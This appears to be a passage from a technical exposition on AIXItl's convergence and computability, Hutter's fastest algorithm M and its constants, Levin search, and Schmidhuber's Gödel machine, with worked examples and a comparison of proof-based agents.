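The third step holds because the winning program's claim is at most its true value, and that program's policy is one of the plans that start with AIXItl's action. So AIXItl's action is within δ of the best. If every other action is worse than the best one by more than 0.02, AIXItl takes the best one as soon as δ falls to 0.02. Because there are finitely many actions, high enough limits rule out every suboptimal action.

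The chain concerns only the current action, so it holds even if AIXItl follows a different program in the next cycle. The losses from successive cycles add up, but over finitely many histories their sum also shrinks to zero as the limits rise. AIXItl's own true value therefore approaches V*. The earlier case in which it claimed 10 and earned 1 can arise only while the limits are too low to allow a program with a better claim in the second cycle.

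Raising a limit can lower AIXItl's true value, even though it never lowers the highest claimed value among the programs AIXItl can choose from. Suppose AIXItl follows a program with a claimed value of 0.4 and a true value of 1. If a higher limit admits a program whose claimed and true values are both 0.5, AIXItl switches to it, and its true value falls to 0.5.

Also, no algorithm can calculate how high the limits must be for every horizon and every δ. Such an algorithm would make V* computable, because one could then run the right p_i.

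Another route to convergence needs far less time per cycle. A policy program can be a table that lists an action and a claim for every history, with a proof that checks the entries one by one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Jan Leike's 2016 thesis, uses a similar table to prove that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's value. The table stores near-copies of AIXI's choices for the first k cycles, with k large enough that discounting makes later rewards negligible. But with 2 actions, 4 percepts and a life of ten cycles, AIXItl's table would need about 153 million entries. At one bit per action, the actions alone would require l to be above 150 million.

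Limits that are high enough for one lifetime may also be too low for a longer one. In their computability paper, Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not computable on any universal machine by constructing an environment that works against a given computable policy. The environment simulates the policy and gives no reward as long as the agent acts as the simulation does. Once the agent acts differently, the environment gives a reward of 1 in every cycle. AIXItl with fixed limits is a computable policy, so there is such an environment for it, and AIXItl would never receive any reward there. AIXI with an infinite horizon would eventually try something else, because the reward it expects from carrying on falls towards zero while the weight it gives this environment does not fall.

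### Why exact ties cause trouble

A function is limit computable if some program can output guesses that converge to the right answer, even if the program never indicates when its guess is correct. Leike and Hutter compare this to an anytime algorithm, which you can stop at any moment to get a provisional answer. Lower semicomputable quantities are a special case in which the guesses never decrease. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, because an ordinary computer cannot even approximate a function that is not.

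Estimates of an action's value only need to get closer and closer to the true value, but the choice of action has to eventually stop changing. If two actions have values of 0.5 and 0.4, a program that picks the action with the higher current estimate will eventually pick the first and stay with it. If both values are exactly 0.5, the estimates might be 0.49 and 0.48, then 0.495 and 0.497, and the program may keep switching between the two actions forever.

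A fixed rule for ties, such as "prefer left", does not solve the problem, because the program would have to know that there is a tie. Leike and Hutter prove this with an environment in which, roughly, going right gives a reward of 1 and going left gives a reward that depends on an infinite list of computations. Left pays 1/2 if the first computation ever finishes, another 1/4 if the second does, and so on, so it is worth exactly 1 only if they all finish. An agent that prefers left in a tie must therefore go left in exactly that case, and no series of guesses can settle this for every such list. Going right is always optimal here, so an agent can get the most reward without following the tie-breaking rule.

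An agent that may fall short of the best value by a small amount ε avoids the problem. Leike and Hutter round the values to a grid. Alternatively, the agent can change its provisional choice only when another action's estimate is ahead by some margin, say 0.01. These changes eventually stop as the estimates converge, and the final choice is at most 0.01 worse than the best. Over a life of m cycles, a margin of ε/m keeps the total loss within ε. Leike and Hutter do not consider the restriction severe, because ε can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate.

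Their abstract states that AIXI is not limit computable, but their results differ between versions of AIXI:

| Version of AIXI | Exact choices | Choices within ε of optimal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed lifetime | Not computable; limit computability unresolved | Limit computable |
| Infinite horizon, iterative value | Not limit computable on some universal machines | Not limit computable on some universal machines |
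| Infinite horizon, recursive value | Not computable; limit computability unresolved | Limit computable |

If AIXItl's action always settled on AIXI's as its limits were raised, running AIXItl with ever higher limits would be an anytime algorithm for AIXI. No such algorithm exists where AIXI is not limit computable, so no series of computable agents that a program can generate will always settle on AIXI's actions there. With a fixed horizon, the argument above still guarantees that AIXItl eventually chooses only optimal actions, though it may keep alternating between tied ones as the limits rise.

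### When an environment stops responding

The two definitions of value in the table differ in how they treat environment programs that stop producing output. The iterative definition, which Hutter used for infinite horizons, counts rewards only in futures that continue to the horizon, while the recursive definition counts every reward received, even if the program later stops producing output.

In Leike and Hutter's example, one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment stops. The other gives a small reward, say 0.01, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The iterative definition assigns the first action a value of zero, so an agent using it takes the 0.01. An agent using the recursive definition takes the 1, and only this agent maximises expected reward in the ordinary sense.

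The choice also affects whether p_i can carry out its plan. Suppose two cycles are left and two environment programs remain, with weights 1/2 and 1/4. Both programs give a reward of 10 in the first cycle whatever the agent does. In the second cycle, going left gives a reward of 0 in both programs. Going right makes the first program run forever without responding, while the second gives a reward of 1.

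Under the iterative definition, p_i plans to go left in the second cycle, because going right would cancel the first program's 10. It claims a value of 10/2 + 10/4 = 7.5. One cycle later, the calculation no longer includes the 10 because it is in the past. Going right is now worth 1/4 and going left nothing, so p_i goes right. Its true value from the start was 11/4 = 2.75, less than it claimed, so VA(p_i) is false. Under the recursive definition, p_i plans from the start to go right, claims 7.75, and keeps to the plan.

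With an infinite horizon, the iterative definition also removes the lower bounds that AIXItl depends on. Suppose an environment program gives a reward of 1 in the first cycle and is still responding in cycle 100. If it stops in cycle 101, its contribution falls from 1 to 0. Justifying a policy program's positive claim would therefore require a proof that some environment programs never stop. By contrast, under the recursive definition with nonnegative rewards, looking further ahead can only add to the total.

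### Which goals keep the value approachable from below

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, ask the same question about goals other than a sum of rewards. They use a utility function that assigns a number to each complete, infinite history. If an environment stops early, they give the history so far the lowest utility that any continuation could have given it. The resulting average is called a Choquet integral. They prove that it is lower semicomputable if the utility function is nonnegative, continuous and lower semicomputable. Continuity means, roughly, that events far enough in the future make almost no difference, which is always true with a fixed horizon.

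For discounted rewards whose minimum is 0, the worst continuation is all zeros, so assuming it gives the recursive value. With negative rewards, the two values differ because the recursive value includes no rewards after the environment stops, whereas the worst continuation would add further losses. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the recursive value is then not lower semicomputable in general.

The Choquet definition of value offers a way to lift AIXItl's ban on negative rewards. The cautious claims described earlier, which deduct the largest possible loss for every environment program still running, never converge to V. They do converge to the Choquet value, because it includes the deduction for programs that run forever. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the ranking of actions unchanged under this definition. In the earlier example, action 0 gave a reward of −1 and action 1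 received no response. If −1 is the lowest possible reward, both actions have a Choquet value of −1, and adding 2 to every reward leaves them tied.

However, the Choquet definition gives a different ideal agent. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment in which action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle n is weighted by 2^(−n). Always taking action 1 has a recursive value of 1, and always taking action 2 has a recursive value of 2/3. Under the Choquet definition, the lost cycles count as if each gave a reward of 1, the lowest in this environment. Always taking action 2 then has a value of 4/3 and is the better choice. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for interpreting a program's failure to respond as the agent's death, but they also say that ignorance about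 what follows does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

### How strong must the formal system be?

The convergence argument needs a proof of VA(p_i) for larger and larger i. Leike's thesis shows that such proofs may not exist. It uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, as the formal system, and alters the machine that runs the policy programs. Before producing its output in cycle k, the machine spends k steps searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If it finds one, it outputs a claimed value of 2, although no true value can exceed 1.

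If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine behaves exactly like an ordinary one. But a proof of VA for any program would also prove that the search never succeeds, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove, by Gödel's theorem. AIXItl's list is therefore empty for every t, l and l_P. The earlier unprovable program didn't empty the list because an unaltered version was still on it, but here the alteration affects every program, including one that always claims 0.

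A stronger system that includes the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom would solve the problem for this machine, but the problem would return for a machine that searches for contradictions in the stronger system. Every such formal system fails for some machine, but if an ordinary machine is chosen first, one can then pick a system that can reason about it. Fixing the lifetime in advance also helps, because Peano arithmetic can verify that a search of a given number of steps finds nothing.

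The system must also be sound, meaning that it proves nothing false about what programs do. Consistency is not enough. For example, Peano arithmetic stays consistent if we add the false axiom that Peano arithmetic contains a contradiction. The extended system then proves that an environment program which gives reward on finding such a contradiction will eventually give it. Policy programs could count this imaginary reward in their claims, and raising l_P would admit more such programs.

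Theorem 13.2.4 in the 2024 textbook by Hutter and colleagues is a convergence theorem for AIXItl. According to Wyeth and Hutter, one can use lower semicomputability to show this convergence, depending on the strength of the proof system. Leike, whose thesis describes AIXItl with a fixed limit on proof length, writes that a simpler approximation converges to AIXI, "unlike AIXItl". This objection is correct if l_P stays fixed, because the proof for p_i eventually becomes too long, or if the formal system cannot prove the necessary facts about the machine. It does not apply if the system is sound and sufficiently strong, the horizon is fixed, and all three limits rise.

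The simpler approximation in the thesis computes near-optimal choices with an anytime algorithm and stops it after a set amount of computation, which is much the same as running p_i by itself. It needs no formal system and no list of 2^l programs, so Leike has good reason to call AIXItl "needlessly complicated" as an approximation to AIXI. AIXItl has the advantage when the limits are far too low for p_i to plan well, because a program with a clever shortcut and a provable claim can still win the vote.

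## How is AIXItl related to Hutter's fastest algorithm for all well-defined problems?

While working on AIXItl, Hutter developed a second algorithm that also uses proofs to select programs. This "fastest algorithm", M, takes an exact specification of a problem and solves it in at most 5 times the time needed by the fastest program with a suitable proof, plus additive terms that include an enormous constant. M could in theory remove the factor of 2^l from AIXItl's computing time per cycle, but only if a faster program provably chooses the same actions as AIXItl after every history.

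Hutter wrote the paper on M in 2000, the year of the first AIXItl reports, and published it in a journal in June 2002. On his page for the paper, he quotes a reviewer who called the result excellent and "unexpected".

### Levin search

Leonid Levin published his search method in 1973. It solves inversion problems, in which we have a value x and a function g that is quick to calculate, and want to find a y such that g(y) = x. In factoring, for example, g multiplies two numbers and x is the number to factor.

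Levin search runs all programs in parallel and gives a program p of l(p) bits a share of 2^(−l(p)) of the computing time. Whenever a program outputs a candidate y, the search calculates g(y) and stops if the result is x. Suppose a 20-bit program factors a certain number in a million steps, including the check. It gets about a millionth of the computing time, so Levin search finishes within about 10^12 steps. In general:

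time of Levin search ≤ 2^(l(p)) × (running time of p on x, plus the time to check its answer)

This holds for every program p that solves the problem, and the factor 2^(l(p)) is the same for every x. Hutter's course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, apply this to NP problems, whose solutions are quick to check. If someone proved that fast programs for all of them exist (P = NP) without finding one, Levin search would already be such a program. It would be slower than the unknown program by a constant factor, so its running time would still be polynomial.

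An even simpler version runs the first program on a list at every second step, the second program at every second remaining step, and so on. This version is slower than Levin search by at most a fixed factor because, as Hutter points out, Levin search is itself a program on the list. The factor is large because each program gets half as many steps as the one before it, so the millionth program gets only one step in 2^1,000,000.

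Levin search depends on being able to check a program's output. It can look for values that make a logical formula true, but it can never show that there are none, because no program's output would let it verify that. It also can't choose an agent's actions, because it has no such check for them.

### Blum's theorem and Hutter's theorem

M is meant to handle problems without such a check and to avoid the factor of 2^(l(p)). Manuel Blum's 1967 proof that some problems have no fastest program seems to be an obstacle. Every program that solves such a problem can be replaced by a much faster one, which can itself be replaced, and so on without end. The improvement can be arbitrarily large. For some problems, any program that takes T steps can be replaced by one that takes at most log T steps on all but finitely many inputs. The programs keep getting longer, and no algorithm can generate the whole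 sequence.

Hutter avoids this obstacle by comparing M only with programs that have a proof of correctness. Let p* be the specification of the problem, for example a slow program that solves it. Let p be any program for which a formal proof shows two things: that p gives the same output as p* on every input, and that p takes at most t_p(x) steps on input x. Hutter's theorem then states that M solves the problem within

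5 × t_p(x) + d_p × time_tp(x) + c_p

Here time_tp(x) is the time needed to compute the bound t_p(x). The constants d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x. Nobody needs to know p, its time bound or the proof in advance.

The middle term is usually small for large inputs, because evaluating a time bound such as 2n³ takes far less time than running the program. Some programs have no such formula, and Hutter's examples include exact programs for the travelling salesman problem and many numerical methods. One can still get a bound by running the program and counting its steps, but that takes about as long as solving the problem. M's guarantee then weakens to a factor of 5 + d_p, where d_p is huge.

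M also solves Blum's problems, so for some of them there is a program p that takes at most log T steps where M takes T. If p had a correctness proof in M's formal system, even this weaker guarantee would limit M to a constant multiple of p's running time, plus another constant. Both cannot be true once p's running time is large, so p has no such proof. M therefore does not use p, and the theorem does not bound M's running time in terms of p's.

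### Three processes in parallel

M consists of three processes that run at the same time and share a list L of programs.

- Process A gets 10% of the computing time. It goes through all formal proofs in order of length, and whenever one shows that a program p is equivalent to p* and has the time bound t_p, it adds the pair to L.
- Process B gets another 10%. It calculates t_p(x) for every pair in L in parallel, with shares of 2^(−l(p) − l(t_p)), and records which program has the lowest bound so far.
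- Process C gets the remaining 80%. It runs the program with the lowest known bound for 1 step, then starts again with whichever program is now best for 2 steps, then for 4, 8, 16 and so on. When a program finishes within its allotted steps, C prints the answer and stops everything.

At the start, when L is empty, C runs p* itself.

B is a form of Levin search that looks for time bounds rather than solutions, which is how M avoids the large factor. Levin search divides its time among all programs because any of them might be the one that works. M has already proved that every program in L works, so it only has to find a fast one. It can do this by comparing the time bounds, without running the programs, and then spend most of its time on one program.

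### Where the constants come from

The factor of 5 comes from C's repeated restarts and its 80% share of the computing time. Suppose the best program needs 1,024 steps and its time bound is exact. C only accepts an answer that arrives in fewer steps than the limit, so its run of 1,024 steps fails. By then it has used 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 1,024 = 2,047 steps. The next run has a limit of 2,048, which brings the total to 4,095, or about 4 times the bound. Since C gets only 80% of the computing time, the overall time is about 4/0.8 = 5 times the bound.

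The additive constant c_p comes mainly from the proof search. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) proofs of up to n bits, and checking one takes on the order of n² steps. A gets 10% of the time, so it finds a proof of n bits within about 10 × 2^(n+1) × n² steps. B then needs up to 10 × 2^(l(p) + l(t_p)) × time_tp(x) more steps to calculate the bound, because it also gets 10% of the time and gives the pair (p, t_p) only a small share of it.

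When B finishes, C may be in the middle of a long run with a worse program. In the worst case C has to complete that run and then do another one of twice the length, which multiplies the delay by 4. This gives Hutter's constants:

d_p = 40 × 2^(l(p) + l(t_p))

c_p = 40 × 2^(n+1) × O(n²), where n is the length of the proof

For a program of 100 bits, a time bound of 50 bits and a proof of 1,000 bits, d_p is about 6 × 10^46 and c_p about 10^309. For a program of the same length, Levin search would have a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. On a problem that both methods can handle, M would be faster than Levin search only on inputs that take the program itself more than about 10^279 steps. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* remarks of both methods that constants beyond 2^500 do not make sense within this universe.

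### Can the factor be smaller than 5?

In the 2002 paper, Hutter notes that giving C a larger share of the time reduces the factor to 4 + ε, for any small ε, and says he could not reduce it further. Hutter's summary of the 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 + ε. Schmidhuber reports the same figure, citing a personal communication from Hutter in 2002. The course slides still use 5.

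The original analysis counts the whole of C's last run, 2,048 steps in the example, although C stops as soon as the program finishes after 1,024. Counting only the steps that C carries out reduces the factor to 3/0.8 = 3.75.

A different rule for C is enough to reach 1 + ε. (This is a derivation, and Hutter may have used another method.) From the time bound of the program it is running, C can calculate the most steps that program can still need. C keeps running the program without restarts, and switches only when B finds another program whose whole time bound is lower than that remainder. Once B has calculated t_p(x), C needs at most t_p(x) more steps to reach an answer, and later switches can only reduce that number. The total time is then at most t_p(x) divided by C's share of the time, plus the delay caused by A and B.

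With C's original share of 80%, the factor is 1.25. If C gets 98% and A and B get 1% each, the factor falls to about 1.02, but A and B take ten times as long. The exponential terms remain, so this change doesn't make M any more practical to use.

### Matrix multiplication

Hutter illustrates the theorem with multiplying two n × n matrices, counting each arithmetic operation as one step. The schoolbook method takes n²(2n − 1) steps, so 2n³ is a valid time bound. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes about c × n^2.81 steps for some constant c. Evaluating that formula takes only on the order of log² n steps. By the theorem, if we build M from the schoolbook method, M takes at most 5c × n^2.81 steps plus lower-order terms, even if we don't know Strassen's method.

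This guarantee is of little use for a method we already know. But Hutter noted that nobody knew whether any method takes only d × n² log n steps for a constant d. If such a method and the required proofs existed, M would automatically take at most about 5d × n² log n steps.

Such a method does not exist. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that any arithmetic method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. That exceeds n² log₂ n once n passes about four million, and a larger constant d only raises this threshold. The exponent is formalised in the proof checker Lean, and *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026)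 describes an independent rebuild that passed two separate checkers.

The matching upper bound came a few weeks earlier. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, constructs, for every γ > 0, a method that takes on the order of n^(9/4 + γ) operations. Hutter's theorem therefore now promises that M takes at most

5 × a × n^(9/4 + γ) steps, plus lower-order terms

for every γ > 0, where the constant a depends on γ. The same M satisfies all of these bounds at once, so its exponent is 9/4, and no arithmetic method has a lower one. The lower bound applies to methods that only add, subtract, multiply and divide the entries. M may also run programs that manipulate the entries' individual bits, and the bound does not cover those.

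M already had this exponent when Hutter described it, although nobody knew. It did not need Pass's construction either, because fast methods of this kind repeat a single finite formula for multiplying small matrices, and one can verify such a formula by multiplying it out. A suitable formula only has to exist for each γ, since A will eventually find a proof that it works.

In practice, M would be a slower way to run the schoolbook method. If the proof is 1,000 bits long, the constant c_p alone exceeds the schoolbook method's running time unless the matrices have more than about 10^103 rows. For smaller matrices, C would finish the schoolbook calculation before A was certain to have found the better method.

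Hutter also chose this example because he thought Levin search could not handle it. Levin search has to check each candidate answer, and he knew of no faster way to check a product than to calculate it. But Rūsiņš Freivalds had published a faster, randomised check in the 1970s. To test whether AB = C, one picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes on the order of n² steps and catches a wrong product at least half the time, so 20 repetitions miss one with a probability of at most one in a million. For large matrices, the check is much faster than multiplication, which requires about n^(9/4) operations. Levin search could use it if we accept a small chance of error, but would still have its factor of 2^(l(p)).

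### Why M cannot prove its own correctness

The construction of M also implies that a fast program for a problem need not be long or full of special tricks. M consists of a fixed piece of code plus the text of p*, and we can replace p* with the shortest program provably equivalent to it. The result is at most a constant number of bits longer than that shortest program, and Hutter's time bound still holds for it, with different constants. This is why the title of Hutter's paper calls the algorithm both the fastest and the shortest.

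Peter van Emde Boas pointed out that M's own formal system cannot prove that M solves the same problem as p*, although it does. If the system were inconsistent, it could prove any statement, including that a program which always prints 0 is equivalent to p* and takes one step. On an input for which M ran long enough, A would find that proof and C would print 0. So a proof within the system that M is always right would also prove the system's consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

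Hutter's proof that M is correct is therefore about the formal system and made from outside it. It assumes that the system proves nothing false about programs. We need the same assumption to trust AIXItl's proofs of VA(p).

M is therefore never on its own list L. AIXItl is not among its own candidates either, but for more practical reasons, because it is far too slow and sometimes overestimates the reward it will get. M has no speed limit, so the only obstacle is the missing proof. A second M with a stronger formal system could put the first one on its list.

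### Chedid's variant

*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) proposes a simpler version of M that runs in rounds with a budget of t = 2, 4, 8, ... steps. In each round, it searches all proofs of up to log t bits for programs that are equivalent to p* and have a time bound. It spends part of the budget calculating those bounds, then runs the program with the lowest bound for up to t steps. Chedid gives the running time as O(l(f)²) × t_p(x), which has no exponential term, where l(f) is the length of the proof for p.

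If that were correct, P would equal NP, meaning that every NP problem could be solved in polynomial time. Given a logical formula, let p* be a program that ignores its input, tries every combination of true and false, and prints 1 if one of them makes the formula true. If such a combination exists, the program "print 1" is equivalent to p*, and a short proof can show this by presenting the combination and checking it. "Print 1" takes a constant number of steps, so Chedid's algorithm would find the answer in time polynomial in the length of the formula. If it had not finished by then, we would know that no such combination exists.

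Chedid's main error is to assume that the algorithm stops by the time the budget t reaches t_p(x). The algorithm doesn't reach a proof of l(f) bits until log t is at least l(f), so t must be at least 2^(l(f)). With a proof of 1,000 bits and a program that takes a million steps, the claimed bound is about 10^12 steps, but the algorithm cannot reach the proof before t reaches 10^301. The budget must also be large enough to calculate t_p(x), which adds a term like Hutter's d_p × time_tp(x).

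Chedid makes a smaller error in estimating the computation each round needs. The estimate multiplies the number of proofs by l(f)², which assumes that no proof is longer than the one that eventually succeeds. But each round includes proofs of up to log t bits, and this limit grows with the budget, so on large inputs the factor is closer to (log t)² than to a constant.

Giving each proof only t × 2^(−length) steps for checking repairs the second error. A round then takes at most about 3t steps, and the total is at most about 12 times the largest of the time the proof search needs, the time to calculate the bound, and t_p(x). The repaired algorithm is a sequential version of M, with a larger factor than Hutter's and exponential terms of the same kind.

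### How the two constructions differ

M and AIXItl both search blindly through formal proofs and then use only programs that have one. They differ in what the proofs establish.

| | M | AIXItl |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the designer supplies | An exact specification of the output for every input | A formal definition of value, and three limits |
| What a proof shows | The program always gives the specified output within a time bound | The program never claims more than its true value |
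| How it chooses a program | Lowest time bound | Highest claimed value |
| Exponential cost | Proof search and calculation of time bounds | Proof search before the first cycle, and a factor of 2^l in every cycle |

M can only solve a problem if someone can state exactly what the right output is, which is possible for "multiply these matrices" but not for "play chess well." Hutter notes that the theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems. AIXItl doesn't need anyone to specify the right action. Each policy program needs only a justified lower bound on how much reward it will earn, and AIXItl can use these bounds to compare programs that behave quite differently.

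This flexibility is also why AIXItl has to run its whole list in every cycle. The programs on it recommend different actions, and their claims change with every new observation, so AIXItl has to rerun them all to find the highest claim. M can use just one program from its list because they all give the same output, and it loses only time if a faster one turns up.

The two constructions are closest when M cannot quickly calculate time bounds. B then has to run the candidate programs themselves, giving each a small share of time, and M's guarantee has an exponential factor like AIXItl's. Hutter's 2002 paper describes AIXItl as a precursor of M for this case.

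### Applying M to AIXItl

In the later chapter on AIXItl, Hutter expects it to be very hard to remove the factor 2^l while keeping the agent universal. A footnote cites the paper on M for an elegant "theoretical" solution.

We can apply M to AIXItl itself. With fixed limits, AIXItl is an ordinary program that assigns an action to every history, so it can serve as the specification p*. M then searches for a faster program that provably assigns the same actions. AIXI cannot serve as p* because no program computes its actions, so M would never find an equivalent program.

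An agent receives a growing stream of percepts rather than a single input, and Hutter's paper describes how to adapt M to this. M stores everything it has read and written. When C switches to another program, it runs the new program on the stored percepts from the beginning. Because the programs are equivalent, the new one reproduces the past actions and continues from there. A continues its proof search from one cycle to the next, so the constant c_p is added to M's total running time only once.

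Suppose l is 20 bits and t is 1,000 steps, so that AIXItl may need about a billion steps per cycle. If one program on its list provably has the highest claim after every history, that program is equivalent to AIXItl. M will eventually find the proof and then need only a few thousand steps per cycle on average. If one program always has the highest claim in chess openings and another in endgames, M can use a program that combines the two. But if hundreds of thousands of programs each have the highest claim after some histories, and no simple rule predicts which, there may be no faster equivalent program, and M would continue to run AIXItl itself. The theorem limits how much slower M can be than an equivalent program, but it doesn't guarantee that a program faster than AIXItl exists.

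The equivalence also has to be exact. In the earlier example with four programs, AIXItl took the worse of two actions. A program that takes the better one is not equivalent to AIXItl, so M cannot use it and would only compute the same worse action sooner.

The additive constant is much larger here than in the matrix example. To show that a program always does the same as AIXItl, one must prove which policy programs are on AIXItl's list. Doing this directly means writing out the check of every string of l_P bits, which makes the proof at least 2^(l_P) bits long. Since c_p grows exponentially with the length of the proof, c_p would be at least 2^(2^(l_P)). For l_P = 1,000, the exponent alone is about 10^301. A shorter proof may exist, especially in a stronger formal system that can prove general facts about what AIXItl's own system accepts. One could also carry out AIXItl's setup first and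 specify the agent by its finished list, but the proof would then have to include the whole list, which may contain up to 2^l programs.

If the agent's lifetime is fixed in advance, a faster equivalent program always exists, because a table can store AIXItl's action for every possible history, and looking up an action takes very little time. In the earlier ten-cycle example, the table had about 153 million entries. But a proof that the table is correct would be longer than the table, so c_p would be a number with more than 46 million digits. With the example limits used earlier, AIXItl needs about 10^307 steps for its setup and all ten cycles together, so the agent's life would be over long before M was guaranteed to find the table.

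Hutter acknowledges in the chapter's conclusion that M avoids the factor 2^l but introduces an "unfortunately even larger" additive constant. For an agent that runs forever, the time saved would eventually make up for that constant, provided a faster equivalent program exists.

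## Can a better proof search bring the cost down?

A better proof search could shorten AIXItl's setup enormously, but it would not by itself reduce the 2^l × t steps that AIXItl takes in every cycle. Hutter suggests proving VA(p) more cleverly than by enumeration, and mentions genetic algorithms and advanced theorem provers. He concedes that "we seem to have transferred the AI problem just to a different level". He designed AIXItl so that nobody would have to invent an intelligent program, and a sufficiently clever prover would itself be an intelligent program.

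### Checking proofs by sampling

In the paper on M, Hutter raises a more speculative possibility, holographic proofs. These use a redundant format in which any attempt to prove a false statement contains errors almost everywhere. A checker can therefore catch a false proof with high probability by reading a few randomly chosen places. Hutter writes that this exponentially faster checking would reduce M's enormous constants to their logarithms.

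His own analysis of M does not support this. The search time is the number of candidate proofs multiplied by the time to check each one, and sampling reduces only the checking time. In the earlier example with l_P = 1,000, if each check took a single step, the setup would still take about 10^301 steps, down from about 10^307. The redundant format also makes proofs longer, so there would be more strings to check.

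### Shorter setup, same cycles

A good theorem prover reduces the number of candidate proofs instead. It starts from a particular statement, such as VA(p) for one program p, and tries only steps that seem likely to help. But the optimality theorem covers every program with a short enough proof. To preserve it, AIXItl would have to run the prover on all 2^l programs, and the prover would have to find a proof of up to l_P bits whenever one exists. No known prover does this quickly, though one could if P = NP, because finding a short proof is an NP problem. The setup would then take about 2^l times some power of l_P. If l = 100, l_P = 1000 and the power is three, that is about 10^39 steps.

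A less demanding option is to run a clever prover alongside the blind search, much as M runs its three processes side by side. AIXItl could start acting as soon as it had one program on its list, and add others as their proofs were found. Its claim would always be at least as high as the claim of any program found so far. The blind search would be needed only to complete the list, in the very distant future.

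A better prover doesn't shorten the cycles, and it may lengthen them by adding programs to the list. A routine that justifies claims by direct calculation works with any action rule, so a prover that can reason about programs in general may need only one proof to admit a trillion of them. If AIXItl kept only a thousand programs, with t at a million steps, an ordinary computer would need about a second per cycle. But the guarantee would cover only those thousand, and someone would have to choose them well.

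AIXItl can drop some programs without weakening its guarantee. If it can prove that program A's claim is always at least as high as program B's, it can remove B. The guarantee still covers B because AIXItl's own claim is at least as high as A's. For example, it needs only one of the many programs that always claim 0. But it would have to keep specialists, such as the earlier chess programs for openings and endgames. Nobody knows how many of the 2^l programs are such specialists.

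### The Gödel machine

AIXItl and M both search for proofs with fixed code that cannot improve itself, so their slowdown stays the same. Schmidhuber (2003) criticises them for this in *Gödel Machines* and estimates that the slowdown is typically a factor far above 10^1000.

Schmidhuber's alternative, the Gödel machine, can rewrite all of its own software. It starts with a problem solver, which may be any learning algorithm, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, the cost of computing, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected reward over the rest of the machine's life. It then works as follows:

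1. The searcher runs many programs that write proofs, and divides its time among them as in Levin search.
2. One of these programs proposes a piece of replacement code, which may change any part of the software, including the searcher.
3. The program tries to prove a "target theorem": that switching to the replacement at a stated time gives higher utility than leaving the software as it is.
4. If it succeeds, and the stated time has not yet passed, the machine switches to the replacement at that time.
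5. If the new software still contains a proof searcher, the search for further improvements continues.

The proof-writing programs cannot produce an invalid proof, because they can extend a proof only with special instructions that add an axiom, apply a rule of inference, or record the machine's current memory contents.

Searching for programs that write proofs can be much faster than searching for the proofs themselves. Suppose a proof consists of 10,000 similar cases and is a million bits long, but a 200-bit program with a loop can write it. Blind enumeration would try about 2^1,000,000 strings before finding the proof. Levin search would take about 2^200 times as long as the program needs, which is much less time but still far too long. AIXItl could use this method without needing the ability to rewrite itself.

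Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that making it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another one. The proof is short because the target theorem already includes this comparison. Suppose the machine can expect a future reward of 10 without any rewrites and 12 with a certain rewrite, but the searcher would soon find another rewrite worth 15. Leaving the software as it is then has a utility of nearly 15, so the target theorem for the first rewrite is false and the machine waits. Schmidhuber assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but the result, as with AIXItl, needs the stronger assumption that they prove nothing false.

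Schmidhuber lists four main differences from Hutter's algorithms:

- A Gödel machine can reduce constant slowdowns that AIXItl and M can never escape, provided it can prove the benefit.
- Its optimality theorem relies on the fact that the machine can change any of its software, whereas Hutter's results rely on dividing time cleverly among fixed parts.
- It has to prove only what matters for its goal. M looks for programs that are correct on every input, even when it has only one input to deal with. (AIXItl has a similar problem, since VA(p) covers every history and the agent lives through only one.)
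- It can use any utility function that someone can formalise, such as worst-case reward, and does not need a lower semicomputable distribution over environments.

In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a Gödel machine starts with AIXItl as its problem solver, and the best policy is to press a lever repeatedly. AIXItl earns no reward during its setup. With suitable axioms, a short proof can show that it is better to abandon the setup and start pressing. The proof only has to show which option has the higher utility, without calculating either utility. A Gödel machine could therefore use comparisons that AIXItl may miss, like the one in the earlier example of the driver choosing between two routes.

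### What a Gödel machine still has to prove

The target theorem can be harder to prove than VA(p), which requires only a lower bound on a value. Without a direct comparison, the machine needs an upper bound on what it could achieve by continuing to search. If the replacement code will also act on proofs, the machine must also reason about the results of those proofs, and Löb's theorem limits what it can show about them. Schmidhuber acknowledges that in some environments the machine can never prove a target theorem, and that a realistic machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove with its limited time and memory.

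The machine must also find its first rewrite with the original searcher. If that takes a 200-bit proof-writing program, the factor of 2^200 applies before the machine has improved. Schmidhuber leaves open which useful theorems to add to the axioms to make the start easier.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a feasible implementation as elusive until powerful language-model agents arrived, but the best-known system of this newer kind, the Darwin Gödel Machine, does not use proofs.

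### Tests instead of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that it is impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system is beneficial. For example, a new testing tool may help or confuse a coding agent, depending on how its language model was trained. Their system therefore tests each change on coding benchmarks.

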